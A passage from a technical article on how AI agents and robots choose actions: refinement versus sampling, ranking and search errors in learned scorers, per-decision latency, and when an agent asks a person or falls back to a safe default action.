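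Hong and colleagues compared this with sampling several actions and training on the one with the best evaluation. They also trained an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. All three agents started from QwQ-32B.

| Training method | 20 Questions | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| Best of several sampled actions | 31.4% | 51% | 36% |
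| Refined actions | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

Refinement did best on all three tasks, though its lead over sampling was under a point in 20 Questions, a guessing game. The gains were probably larger in customer service because an evaluation can suggest an action that the policy would rarely sample. The method uses refinement only during training, so it suits settings where decisions have to be fast and the builder can retrain the policy.

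### Ranking error and search error

*World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, October 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a selection step can lead to a poor action. In a ranking error, the scorer ranks a worse action above a better one. In a search error, the scorer would have ranked a better action higher, but the system never proposed it.

Let $a^*$ be the truly best action, $a_m$ the scorer's favorite among all possible actions, and $\hat a$ the action the agent executes. The total loss splits into two parts:

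$$Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,\hat a) = \big[Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a_m)\big] + \big[Q(s,a_m) - Q(s,\hat a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the loss from ranking error. More proposals or refinement under the same scorer can't reduce it, because they only bring $\hat a$ closer to $a_m$. The second bracket is the loss from an incomplete search. It can be negative, because when the scorer ranks a bad action highest, the agent may do better by not finding it.

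One baseline in the EVE study shows an extreme case of what looks like ranking error. When V-GPS, a scorer trained on 175,000 demonstrations, chose among π0's actions, π0's success rate fell from 67.1% to 27.3%. The VEGAS experiments give a rough measure of search error. The judge, o3, found at least one correct action among two samples 68.1% of the time, and among ten samples 89.4% of the time. If every step were equally hard, the second figure would be 99.7%, so more samples evidently do little on the hardest steps. A refiner can help most on those steps, as it can on hard math problems.

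Cai and colleagues measured how much refinement improves planning. Their planner uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions. In each of four rounds, it samples 192 short action sequences, predicts the return of each, and centers the next round's samples on the best 32. To refine sequences, the planner copies the best eight and improves each copy with two steps of gradient ascent on the predicted return. It then uses the same model to compare the refined copies with the unchanged originals. After the last round, the agent executes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

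The comparison method spent the same planning budget on extra samples, 248 per round. The experiment tested both methods on 52 trained models, or checkpoints, from 32 simulated movement tasks. On the ten checkpoints where an earlier test had predicted large improvements, refinement gained 67.8 points of return on average, with a 95% interval from 31.9 to 103.6. On the other 42, it gained 0.2 on average, with an interval from −2.9 to 3.4. The average over all 52 is about 13 points, which describes neither group well.

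In the earlier test, refinement had improved the world model's prediction on 51 of the 52 checkpoints. A better score therefore rarely meant much better control. On many of the 42 checkpoints, the predicted improvement was tiny, so the planner had probably left little search error to remove. A few checkpoints seemed to get worse. One that controls a hopping robot lost 40.8 points, though with a standard error of 23.9.

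In a separate experiment to isolate ranking error, the researchers ran all 256 candidates from the planner's first batch in the simulator, ranked them by their actual results, and used the learned model for everything afterwards. The sequence the planner finally chose performed better in all 12 runs. One bad ranking early on had evidently misdirected the later search, so a ranking error can also cause a search error. A real robot can't try 256 actions before choosing one, so this method can diagnose the problem but not fix it.

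Predicting where refinement will help is still hard. The predicted improvement had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual gain on the first 28 checkpoints, but only 0.16 on 24 new ones. Nine of the ten checkpoints with large predicted improvements controlled simulated humanoids or dogs, which have many joints, so the pattern may depend on the type of body.

A builder with a simulator can diagnose both errors by saving some states where the agent failed and running many alternative actions from each. If the pool already held a better action but the scorer ranked it below the chosen one, the scorer needs improvement. If the pool held no better action, and the scorer ranks one highest when the builder adds it, a refiner or more samples should help.

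### Fit the selection step into the time available

The table gives the time per decision for the four systems with reported times. The last column shows how far a car moving at 10 meters per second would travel in that time. The systems ran on different hardware and none of them drives a car, so the distances only give a sense of scale.

| System | Time per decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with extra samples | 8 ms | 0.1 m |
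| Planner with gradient refinement | 41 ms | 0.4 m |
| RoVer, 10 candidates | 93 ms | 0.9 m |
| EVE, 8B verifier | 3.6 s | 36 m |
| VEGAS, 16 candidates | 8 s | 80 m |
| EVE, 72B verifier | 11.6 s | 116 m |

Gradient refinement takes five times as long as extra sampling with the same planning budget because its steps have to run in sequence. The gap narrowed when Cai and colleagues planned for 32 episodes at once, with refinement taking 41–42 ms and sampling 25–26 ms, but a single robot plans for only one episode at a time. They did not test whether refinement still outperforms sampling when both methods get the same amount of time.

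The other systems save time in different ways. RoVer processes the camera images once and reuses the result for every candidate, which cuts the time for ten candidates from 414 to 93 ms. VEGAS runs its 96 model calls in parallel, so they take less than three times as long as one call. EVE calls its verifiers only when the failure detector raises an alarm. A full run with the 72B verifier took 333 seconds on average, compared with 378 seconds for RoboMonkey. RoboMonkey, a competing scorer, needs only about one second each time but runs at every step.

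A low average delay doesn't help if refinement starts just when the robot has to react. The system needs a deadline for each decision and a fallback action, usually the draft, in case refinement isn't finished by then. If the state has changed noticeably while the refiner was working, the reward model should score both actions against the new state, because the revision may suit only the old one.

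### When to ask a person or use a harmless default

Asking a person before acting is the agent's version of abstaining. It makes sense when the expected loss from a wrong action exceeds the cost of the interruption. If the action is wrong with probability $p$, a wrong action costs $L$ and asking costs $c$, the agent should ask when

$$p\,L > c.$$

Suppose canceling the wrong flight would cost a customer 400 dollars, and answering a confirmation question takes 2 dollars' worth of the customer's time. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.5%. A mistaken search of the flight database might waste 5 cents, so asking first is never worthwhile.

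Few reward models can support a threshold as low as 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that accepted actions are wrong less often than that, a builder would need about 600 labeled cases with no mistakes. A safer approach is to list the actions that the agent can't undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people, and require confirmation for all of them regardless of the score. The selection step still reduces the number of bad proposals that people have to catch.

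A robot often has no time to ask, so it needs a harmless default. An arm above an empty table can stop moving, but stopping isn't harmless for a car in fast traffic or an arm holding a hot pan over someone's hand, so the default has to depend on the state. Fixed rules should choose the default rather than the reward model, because the robot needs it most when the reward model is unreliable.

The system should switch to the default when both actions fail a hard check, such as one for predicted collisions, or when the deadline passes before either has cleared it. A failure detector like EVE's could also trigger the default, or call a person if the robot can wait. After a default action, the agent should observe the scene again and propose a new action. If it needs the default several times in a row, it should hand over to a person, because a robot that keeps stopping isn't making progress.
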